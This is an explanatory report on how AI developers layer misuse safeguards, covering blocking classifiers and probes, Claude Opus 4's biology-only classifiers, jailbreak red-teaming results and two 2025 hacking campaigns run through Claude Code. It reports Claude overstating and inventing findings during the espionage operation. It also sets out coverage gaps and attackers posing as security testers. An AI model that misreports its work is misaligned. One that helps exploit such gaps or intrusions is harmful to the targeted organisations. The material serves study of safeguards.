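# Where AI misuse safeguards stop: uneven classifier coverage across hazards, products and models

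## How safeguards are layered and why their coverage is limited

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to large language models, programs that produce text and code in response to written requests. Nearly all requests are harmless. A few come from people who want help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network, and developers use safeguards to stop them. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, from training the model to refuse to closing a customer's account. The strongest safeguards are blocking classifiers, separate models that check traffic in real time and can cut off an answer. Developers do not run them everywhere. A safeguard's coverage is the set of hazards, models, products and users it applies to.

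Classifier coverage changes fast, so a description of it is of little use without a date. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic first put blocking classifiers on a commercial model in May 2025, and they targeted only biological weapons. By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI also ran classifiers against cyber misuse.

### The layers in the order a request meets them

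A provider can check who is asking before any text reaches the model. Account checks tie requests to a person or organisation the provider can later ban, but they cannot show what the account holder intends. They can also loosen protection. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff vet organisations whose legitimate work the classifiers would block, and exempt those that pass. Anyone who steals an exempt customer's access key also gets the exemption, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.

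The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline harmful requests. This refusal training is present wherever the model is used and adds no cost per request, but it can be defeated by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a large set of synthetic jailbreaks against a version of Anthropic's model Claude that had only its refusal training, and the model blocked 14% of them. The set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so this figure does not show how often a model refuses a plain harmful request.

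An input classifier can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it can score only the prompt. An output classifier scores the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time as it appears. It can stop the answer mid-sentence, but it can't retract text the user has already seen. During testing, Sharma and colleagues found that a fault in their deployment let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had triggered.

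The same researchers measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from human attackers. About 14% of these attacks succeeded against refusal training alone. Adding an input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low because many attackers had watered down their questions; even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of the prompts.

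Offline monitoring happens after the answer has been sent, so it cannot stop that answer. The provider analyses stored traffic with classifiers that would be too slow or too expensive to run live. This lets it find misuse that the real-time layers missed and measure how often those layers block innocent people, but only in traffic that it keeps.

Through enforcement, the provider can respond to what monitoring finds by banning an account, turning the classifiers back on for an exempt customer, or retraining a classifier against a newly discovered jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a jailbreak this way in one to ten days, but that fixing a flaw in the design itself would take weeks or months. In one test, its staff generated variations on known attacks, retrained the classifier on them, and tried it on attacks from a later period. The attacks' success rate fell from 11%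 to 0.53%.

These safeguards work best against someone who needs repeated access. Anthropic's main worry in 2025 was a person without expertise who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, and a ban in the second week would set that person back badly. A ban would come too late to stop someone who needed only one answer. Anthropic conceded that its protection was lower against threats of that kind, which it thought less likely.

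### How Constitutional Classifiers are built

Anthropic's blocking classifiers come from a method that Sharma and colleagues call Constitutional Classifiers. The method starts with a constitution, a written list of what users may and may not ask for. For chemical weapons, permitted requests include explanations of high-school chemistry, and prohibited ones include help acquiring restricted chemicals. If the list leaves out permitted requests, a classifier tends to treat the whole subject as dangerous.

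A language model without safety training then writes thousands of requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and add harmless requests from contractors. They then train existing language models on this data to distinguish permitted exchanges from prohibited ones.

The output classifier has the harder job, because it must judge an answer it has only partly seen. At every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_T$, with label $y=1$ if the whole is harmful and $y=0$ if not, training minimises

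$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum penalises a wrong estimate at each point in the answer. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-word training objective, which keeps the underlying language model from drifting. In use, the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold chosen by the developers. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent users.

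The same method can produce a classifier for another hazard, given a new constitution and new synthetic examples, so the narrow coverage in 2025 was a choice based on costs.

The published results come from two different systems, which are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past the safeguards for most requests in a domain. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the 3,000-hour result describes a system too restrictive for any company to sell.

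The better-known figures come from an improved version with smaller classifiers and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% on automated tests. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. These tolerable increases were measured on a different system from the one in the long human trial. Results with human testers were less favorable in a public demonstration in February 2025. Of 339 people who got past at least one of eight chemical-weapons questions, four answered all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

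### Cheaper cascades and probes

A 23.7% increase in computing costs is large for a safeguard against a hazard that involves almost no customers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced that cost in stages.

The researchers first replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together, because some harm is apparent only when both are considered. This increased the compute needed for classification by half. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and sends only the most suspicious part, about a tenth, to the larger one. Because a flag from the small classifier triggers a second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate more false positives at that stage.

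In the last step, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations, the internal numbers it already computes while writing. In their worked example, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) determines the outcome.

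| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing overhead (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

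Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold reduction in added computing, measured against an exchange classifier that needs more computing than the older design. Compared with the older design, the reduction is closer to twenty-nine-fold.

The other columns need more careful interpretation. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Measured from the older design in the same table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The vulnerability rates are based on small counts. Testers found thirteen vulnerabilities in the older design and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the two-stage cascade's rate, that many attempts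 would have turned up one or two. The final system is probably no weaker than the cascade and uses far less compute, but one discovery is too little evidence to show that it is stronger.

Google DeepMind developed a similar design for cyber misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini model and used a full language model only when the probe was unsure. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. OpenAI also screens in two tiers for biology, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but its first tier only separates biology from other subjects.

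### Why developers keep coverage narrow

Cheap classifiers remove one reason for narrow coverage. The other is the number of innocent requests they block.

Take an invented example. A provider receives ten million requests, ten of them harmful, and runs a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand:

$$(10{,}000{,}000 - 10) \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ wrongly blocked requests}$$

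Even if the classifier also catches all ten harmful requests, only about one blocked request in a thousand is harmful. Better detection of harm hardly helps, since there are only ten cases to find. Halving the false-positive rate would spare 5,000 people. Adding a classifier for a second hazard, with the same error rate, would bring the number of wrongly blocked requests close to 20,000 if the two classifiers err on different requests.

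Measurements also suggest that broader coverage leads to more wrongful refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to a constitution for CBRN weapons in general, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of production traffic, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points for chemical weapons alone. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a rate and the second an increase, but the gap is wide.

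False positives also fall mostly on people whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden subject, so an average rate understates how often they are blocked. In the retraining test described earlier, Anthropic reported that wrongful blocks on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A biologist who has one in five questions blocked may well switch to another service, even if the rate across all users is 0.05%, which a chat service can consider acceptable.

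Cyber misuse is even harder to detect. Kramár and colleagues note that a request to attack a system looks much like a request to defend one, and somewhat like everyday programming. The probe they chose for further experiments wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. In setting their thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting follows from the arithmetic above, because attacks are so rare that if a classifier were tuned mainly to catch them, nearly all the requests it blocked would be harmless.

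In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic gave another argument for keeping classifiers narrow. If they block only a few uses, few people have a reason to look for a way around them. This is plausible but hard to test.

Developers accept more wrongful blocking when they think the potential harm is more severe. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, about a 2026 model, defends restrictions that interfere with legitimate biology on the ground that misuse could be catastrophic. Offline monitoring largely avoids this tradeoff because a false alarm creates some extra analysis for the provider but doesn't affect the user. It can therefore cover more hazards than blocking can.

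### How a capability threshold triggers safeguards

Developers use written policies to decide which hazards warrant safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that reaches this threshold must have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are measures against misuse and theft of the model.

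The policy sets safeguards separately for each model. Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. If so, it runs a comprehensive assessment and tries to show that the model falls well short of the threshold. If it cannot show this, it must treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under the older standard.

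For other hazards, the same policy required different safeguards or none. A model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher would need stronger protection against theft and a written case about its own goals, but no classifiers against misuse. The policy set no threshold for cyber operations, which Anthropic listed as a capability to keep studying, partly because the same skills might help defenders. If a model improved at both biology and hacking, only the improvement in biology would oblige Anthropic to add safeguards.

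Anthropic adopted its first such policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that no one could tell whether they had passed them (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, the models did well on most tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution.

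### The four dimensions of coverage

A safeguard's coverage can be limited by hazard, model, product surface or user. Saying that a company "has classifiers for biological weapons" identifies only the hazard.

A hazard domain is a group of misuses that a policy treats as a single category, such as cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Safeguards can cover less than the domain that triggered them. For example, Anthropic's threshold in 2025 covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but its first classifiers covered only one.

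Coverage differs between models because thresholds apply to each model separately. A developer usually sells an expensive flagship, smaller and cheaper models, and older versions. Models below the threshold may have only refusal training and routine monitoring. Whether that matters depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with other available tools. A weak model with light safeguards may give a would-be attacker very little uplift.

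A product surface is a way of reaching a model, such as a chat application, a programming interface (API), a cloud partner's service or an internal tool. The same model can have different layers of safeguards on each surface. In May 2025 Anthropic stated that its real-time classifiers were consistent across environments, including third parties', while offline monitoring had "some technical implementation differences". It kept the details for partners' environments confidential. Before the company offered an existing model on a new surface, its Responsible Scaling Officer was to consider whether the safeguards would still work there.

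Safeguards can also differ between users of the same model and product. Anthropic lets vetted customers work without some of its classifiers, and OpenAI's trusted access programme relaxes certain cyber safeguards for people it has checked. Protection against misuse then depends on how well the companies vet these users and monitor their activity afterwards, and on how well the users guard their credentials.

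## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: classifiers for biological weapons on one model

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Only Opus 4 came with blocking classifiers, and they covered only help with biological weapons, although the ASL-3 standard they were deployed under concerned all CBRN weapons. Anthropic explained its reasons in two reports that month, one describing the new protections and the other arguing that they were sufficient.

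### A precaution decided in advance

Anthropic chose to strengthen its safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed under ASL-2, the older standard of refusal training and routine monitoring. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and staff expected a successor to come close to the policy's threshold soon. Anthropic therefore wanted the new protections in place before the policy required them, and it expected their first version to need a lot of repair.

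Anthropic was still running the tests when it released Opus 4. In its launch announcement, the company said it could remove or adjust the protections if it later found that the model fell short of the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's modelling suggested a person might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

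### Why Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) contains the evidence for treating the two models differently. In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had either Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 without safeguards. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic measured uplift as each group's score divided by the control group's.

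| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× |
| Long virology task 1 (score out of 1) | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in |
| Long virology task 2 (score out of 1) | 0.635 | 0.720 | Same as for task 1 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

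Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models. They reported substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon, and only minor improvement in Sonnet 4. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attempts.

These results show a gap between the models more clearly than they show which side of the threshold either was on. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the limit to rule out danger. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, points out that no model could have reached the 5× line in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have yielded only 4×.

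The case for leaving Sonnet 4 under the older standard is weaker than the case for protecting Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored between the rule-out and rule-in lines on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's own procedure called for further evaluation, but Anthropic noted only that the model was below the rule-in line. In the planning trial, the margins around Sonnet 4's score overlapped with those of both the control group and the Opus 4 group. Participants had also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

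### From CBRN weapons to biological weapons

The body of the launch announcement describes classifiers that block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". The restriction to biology appears in footnotes. In the activation report's footnote, Anthropic added that it was considering extending the classifiers to some other CBRN threats. Anthropic focused on biological weapons because it believed that such weapons "account for the vast majority of the risk", according to the announcement as quoted in a comment under *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*.

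Anthropic's testing also focused on biology. It ran no chemical evaluations of its own and drew on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results. The evidence that moved Opus 4 to ASL-3 was therefore mostly about biology, and the classifiers had the same focus. That focus does not show that Opus 4 was safe in chemistry, because Anthropic had far less evidence of its own there.

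Anthropic reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it runs a separate nuclear classifier on Claude traffic as part of its system for identifying misuse. For chemical weapons, the system card mentions "some mitigations" without describing them.

A classifier for one kind of weapon does not obviously satisfy a standard written for four. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". In the safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might think the standard also requires protection against unlikely paths, or safeguards that never fail, but it considered the burden of such measures disproportionate.

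The policy's wording supports part of this reading, because it calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be unnecessary if safeguards had to be perfect. But allowing imperfect safeguards does not explain why they covered only biological weapons, since an imperfect classifier could also have covered chemical weapons. The biology-only scope depends on Anthropic's judgement about where most of the risk lay. Under the policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards met the standard.

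The system card shows that the classifiers changed little outside biology. Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests on subjects from cyberattacks to hate speech. Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 98.43% of them without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. The classifiers blocked every harmful answer to the biology prompts, but those prompts were a small part of the total. Sonnet 4, which had no ASL-3 classifiers, reached 98.99%. Because the requests were simple, these results are weak evidence of how the models handle jailbreaks, which Anthropic built the classifiers to stop.

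### The novice who needs months of help

Anthropic's argument begins with the attacker described earlier, a novice who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. After consulting biosecurity experts from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, the company concluded that a novice would need repeated advice because making a biological weapon takes extensive knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually involves one or more bottlenecks.

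The novice needs a universal jailbreak, because a method that fails at a bottleneck leaves them stuck there. The jailbreak also has to preserve the accuracy and detail of the answers, because a novice cannot easily tell when an answer is wrong. Anthropic calls such a method a "highly effective universal jailbreak". It says anyone could easily find one for most AI models that relied on refusal training, and that the ASL-3 deployment standard was meant to change that.

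By the same reasoning, Anthropic did not aim to stop someone extracting a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, or to defeat a jailbreak that worked on only a few questions. It measured harm against what an attacker could have done with the tools available in 2023, so information already easy to find counted for little.

Anthropic also expected the classifiers' narrow scope and the exemptions for legitimate work to leave fewer people with a reason to look for a jailbreak. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks to attract people who looked anyway. A skilled tester who found one in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the maximum payment.

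The incentive argument is reasonable for customers whose work the classifiers interrupt, but many people attack AI models for sport or reputation. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* says outsiders were already reporting jailbreaks of Opus 4 on launch day. According to a comment there, the attacks concerned chemical weapons, which the classifiers did not cover. The attacks showed that narrow scope had not kept people from trying to jailbreak the model, though they did not test the biological classifiers.

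From these premises, Anthropic estimated that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly known on at most one day in every five to ten. It expected such jailbreaks to be hard to find and thought it would notice and fix most of them quickly. The estimate is a judgement, with no published calculation behind it. Anthropic also said it would consider it somewhat worse for its output classifiers to be down and harmful answers to get through than for a jailbreak to be circulating for the same period.

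### What the pre-release tests measured

Before launch, Anthropic ran the new classifiers on several sets of questions and counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or an answer sampled from a model. Some sets tested whether the classifiers recognise undisguised dangerous biology (coverage), and others tested whether they still recognise it inside a jailbreak (robustness).

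| Test set | Contents | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | Public questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT (Virology Capabilities Test) | Difficult virology questions that exclude some clearly hazardous information | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Material from a trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| Transformed harmful questions | About 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
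| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty | Jailbreaks that had drawn at least half the detail an unguarded model would give | 98.3% |

The first two scores are low, but Anthropic did not aim for 100% on either set. WMDP and VCT leave out the most dangerous material because publishing it would itself have been a risk. A working virologist might ask many of the remaining questions, so a classifier that blocked all of them would probably block a lot of ordinary science. The two scores mainly show how often the classifiers blocked questions in neighbouring subjects. The internal trial was closer to the threat Anthropic had in mind, and there the classifiers missed nothing. However, the number of items was not published, so it is hard to know how strong that evidence is.

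The 99.7% robustness figure comes from a large test set, but that set contains only 25 underlying questions, all disguised with methods Anthropic already knew. Anthropic first removed disguises so complex that even a model without safeguards could not answer the questions, which is fair because such attacks would not help anyone. The answers used in the robustness comparison came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

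The new classifiers missed 1.7% of the bug-bounty attacks, compared with 6.9% for Anthropic's early prototype. This was encouraging because the prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. But the test used recorded attacks, and a person facing the new classifiers would adjust to them.

### Red-teaming and its limits

The public challenge of February 2025 described earlier, in which four of 339 people answered all eight questions, tested different classifiers that protected against chemical weapons. In the safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. The last question alone took at least three hours, so a method that worked on one question did not simply carry over to the next.

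The challenge may have been easier or harder than a real attack. Participants received a score for each answer and could adjust their approach, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A novice trying to build a weapon would have no such scores. But the participants were mostly hobbyists or professionals attacking a demonstration, and a determined group could spend far more than 50 hours.

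Anthropic also reported that jailbreaks made answers worse. Across the eight questions, successful attackers obtained on average about 70% of the detail that an unguarded model gave, though on one question they obtained slightly more than the unguarded model gave. The average may overstate the loss of detail, since participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score.

The classifiers that Anthropic put on Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge, and it had tuned the release candidates to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic acknowledged that either change could make the classifiers easier to defeat, and it did not guarantee that the deployed system was as strong as the one in the challenge. Before launch, its bug bounty and other testing had found several methods of extracting relevant biological information. Most produced badly degraded answers, and Anthropic reported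 that it had a fix for each method.

The company ran a small trial to test whether a jailbreak found by an expert would still help a novice. It divided 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had internet search, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a protected model with a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both.

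The trial supports the claim that this jailbreak removed most of the model's usefulness. With eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also warned against applying the result to other jailbreaks.

Later government testing found more serious weaknesses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) reports that American and British government testers discovered universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to restructure the safeguards. The testers had internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores, which ordinary attackers lack. Still, the episode suggests that retraining a classifier for a few days will not repair every flaw.

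### Exempt users and partner platforms

From the start, Anthropic exempted some applicants from the classifiers. An applicant needed an established relationship with the company, and staff checked that it was legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed the usage policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy permits such exemptions only if other controls give "equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic argued that the vetting, continued monitoring and its power to turn the classifiers back on met this standard.

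Anthropic judged it unlikely that access keys would be stolen or that a malicious customer would pass the vetting. Neither report states how many organisations held exemptions or how often the company refused one, so an outsider cannot check that judgement.

On partner platforms, another company's systems may stand between Anthropic and the user. The policy addresses these platforms in a single criterion, which requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet all the other requirements even when they run in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". The criterion does not require every layer to be identical. Anthropic met the documentation requirement internally.

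The real-time classifiers were consistent across environments, but rapid response and offline monitoring had technical differences. Those two layers matter because Anthropic's estimate of how long a jailbreak would survive assumes the company can detect misuse and respond quickly. If detection were slower on a partner's platform, a jailbreak might last longer there even with the same classifiers. The public reports don't include enough information to estimate the difference.

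Anthropic promised to test whether its safeguards were consistent across its products, but it later found that its contractor platforms had lacked the biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months.

### If the threat model is wrong

The two main assumptions in the safeguards report are that the attacker needs sustained help and that he is pursuing the kind of weapon the classifiers cover. Anthropic thought attackers who fit these assumptions posed most of the risk.

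Short-term help might be enough for someone to obtain a good plan in a day or two and then carry it out over months without asking anything more. Anthropic raised this possibility itself and said it had no confident view of how likely it was. The planning trial gives some reason to take it seriously, because participants had at most two days with Opus 4 and still produced plans that scored two and a half times as high as the control group's. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, and a written plan is still far from a weapon. But part of the evidence that led Anthropic to protect the model came from measuring short-term help, while its safeguards were designed mainly against long-term help.

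The estimate of one day in five to ten would be much less reassuring in this case. Over a 60-day project, it would mean a working jailbreak on as many as 6 to 12 days. Someone who needs fresh advice after each failed experiment would often have no working jailbreak, but someone who can save up his questions needs only one of those days. He would have his answers before Anthropic fixed the jailbreak or banned the account.

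The classifiers would still help, since they are meant to block dangerous answers however many a person wants. That person would also need a jailbreak that left the answers usable. Anthropic therefore still claimed a significant reduction in risk, but conceded that it was harder to be sure.

The outcome is worse if the second assumption fails. The biological classifiers would not cover requests for help with a chemical weapon. Refusal training, routine monitoring and the unspecified chemical mitigations would remain, but Anthropic had described refusal training as easy to defeat with publicly known methods. The report acknowledges that protection is lower here and relies on the view that chemical threats are less likely. That view might justify the order in which Anthropic built its classifiers, but it provides no protection if it is wrong.

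The argument also depends on the capability assessment of Sonnet 4, because anyone blocked by the classifiers on Opus 4 could turn to Sonnet 4, which had none. In the planning trial, Opus 4 raised scores by 38 percentage points over the internet alone, but by only 21 over Sonnet 4. If an attacker could get past Sonnet 4's refusal training, 21 points would be a better estimate than 38 of how much help the classifiers on Opus 4 withheld. These are averages from very small groups, and a plan's score does not directly measure danger. The comparison still shows why putting classifiers on Opus 4 alone required good evidence that Sonnet 4 was well below the threshold, which the virology tasks did not provide.

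## Cyber misuse of Claude in 2025: a hazard outside the blocking classifiers

The blocking classifiers that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 covered biological weapons. The company later published detailed accounts of two hacking operations that had relied on Claude: an extortion scheme, disclosed in August, and an espionage campaign, disclosed in November. Both attackers used Claude Code, a product that lets the model run commands and write software on a user's machine. Anthropic did not name the model version in either case, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers used Opus 4, which had the new classifiers, or a model without them. The version would have made little difference, since a classifier trained to recognise dangerous biology is not designed to detect a network intrusion.

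### The extortion operation

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a cybercriminal (tracked as GTG-2002) who may have attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than encrypting files as ordinary ransomware does. The ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

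The operator used Claude at every stage. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped collect passwords, disguised malicious programs, sorted the stolen records, worked out how much to demand based on a victim's finances, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic did not estimate what percentage of the work Claude did. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". But Anthropic wrote in its November report that humans were still very much directing the same operation. Both descriptions can be true if Claude took part in every stage while a person directed it, which is a weaker claim than "end-to-end" suggests.

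Anthropic did not disclose how it found the operation. It banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners, and began work on a classifier for this type of activity and on another detection method. A summary post quoted by Tenable (2025) describes the classifier as already developed, but the full report says only that work on it had begun. In both accounts, the classifier was meant to find such activity sooner, and Anthropic did not claim that it could block a response.

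### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, a few weeks after that disclosure, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

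The group had built a framework that ran several instances of Claude at once, each on a separate part of an intrusion. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to a break-in and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, with five to twenty minutes of human attention.

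Anthropic based its estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but it did not define the unit of work it was counting. Choosing a target is one decision among thousands of operations, so it barely affects such a count, however much the campaign depends on it. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were public information, so the operators had to check its output.

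In both cases the attackers posed as legitimate security testers when dealing with the model. Anthropic's only explanation of how it caught GTG-1002 is that the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its cyber-focused classifiers and started prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The evidence suggested that the group had already handed its access to victims' networks to other teams, which banning its accounts could not undo.

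### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Almost everything public about these operations comes from Anthropic, and security professionals complained that they could not check the November report. It contained no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses or file signatures) that let defenders search their own systems for the same attacker. One consultant quoted by The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said that Anthropic had not answered its technical questions. It also quoted security researcher Daniel Card, who dismissed the report as "marketing guff" while granting that AI is "a super boost". heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that several independent experts doubted the report's account of how autonomous the attack was.

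The missing indicators are weak evidence that the campaign never happened, since Anthropic said it had notified victims and authorities, who could have contradicted it. They give more reason to be careful with the 80–90% figure, which nobody outside the company can reproduce. Anthropic sells the model that the figure makes look capable, and its report also recommends AI to security teams. However, a company writing pure marketing would probably have left out the invented passwords.

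The figure also matters for judging how much a blocking classifier could have achieved. Cutting off Claude would have crippled the campaign if Claude supplied most of the skilled labour, but would only have slowed the group if Claude mainly ran familiar tools for people who could have run them anyway. Anthropic reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools and hardly used advanced exploits of its own. Another critic in the BleepingComputer article argued that existing defences would probably detect such tools.

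### Which cyber safeguards applied in 2025

Claude had four protections against cyber misuse when these attacks took place. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, its usage policy prohibited malicious hacking, its classifiers looked for suspicious activity, and its staff banned the accounts they traced. Anthropic said it "improved" its cyber-focused classifiers after GTG-1002, which implies that it already had some. These classifiers helped with detection, but neither report mentions one cutting off an answer.

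Anthropic very likely did not routinely block cyber requests in 2025, because in February 2026 it still described such blocking as a future possibility. It wrote in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that it "may choose to implement real-time interventions, including blocking traffic we detect as malicious", and in the launch announcement that it might do so "in the near future".

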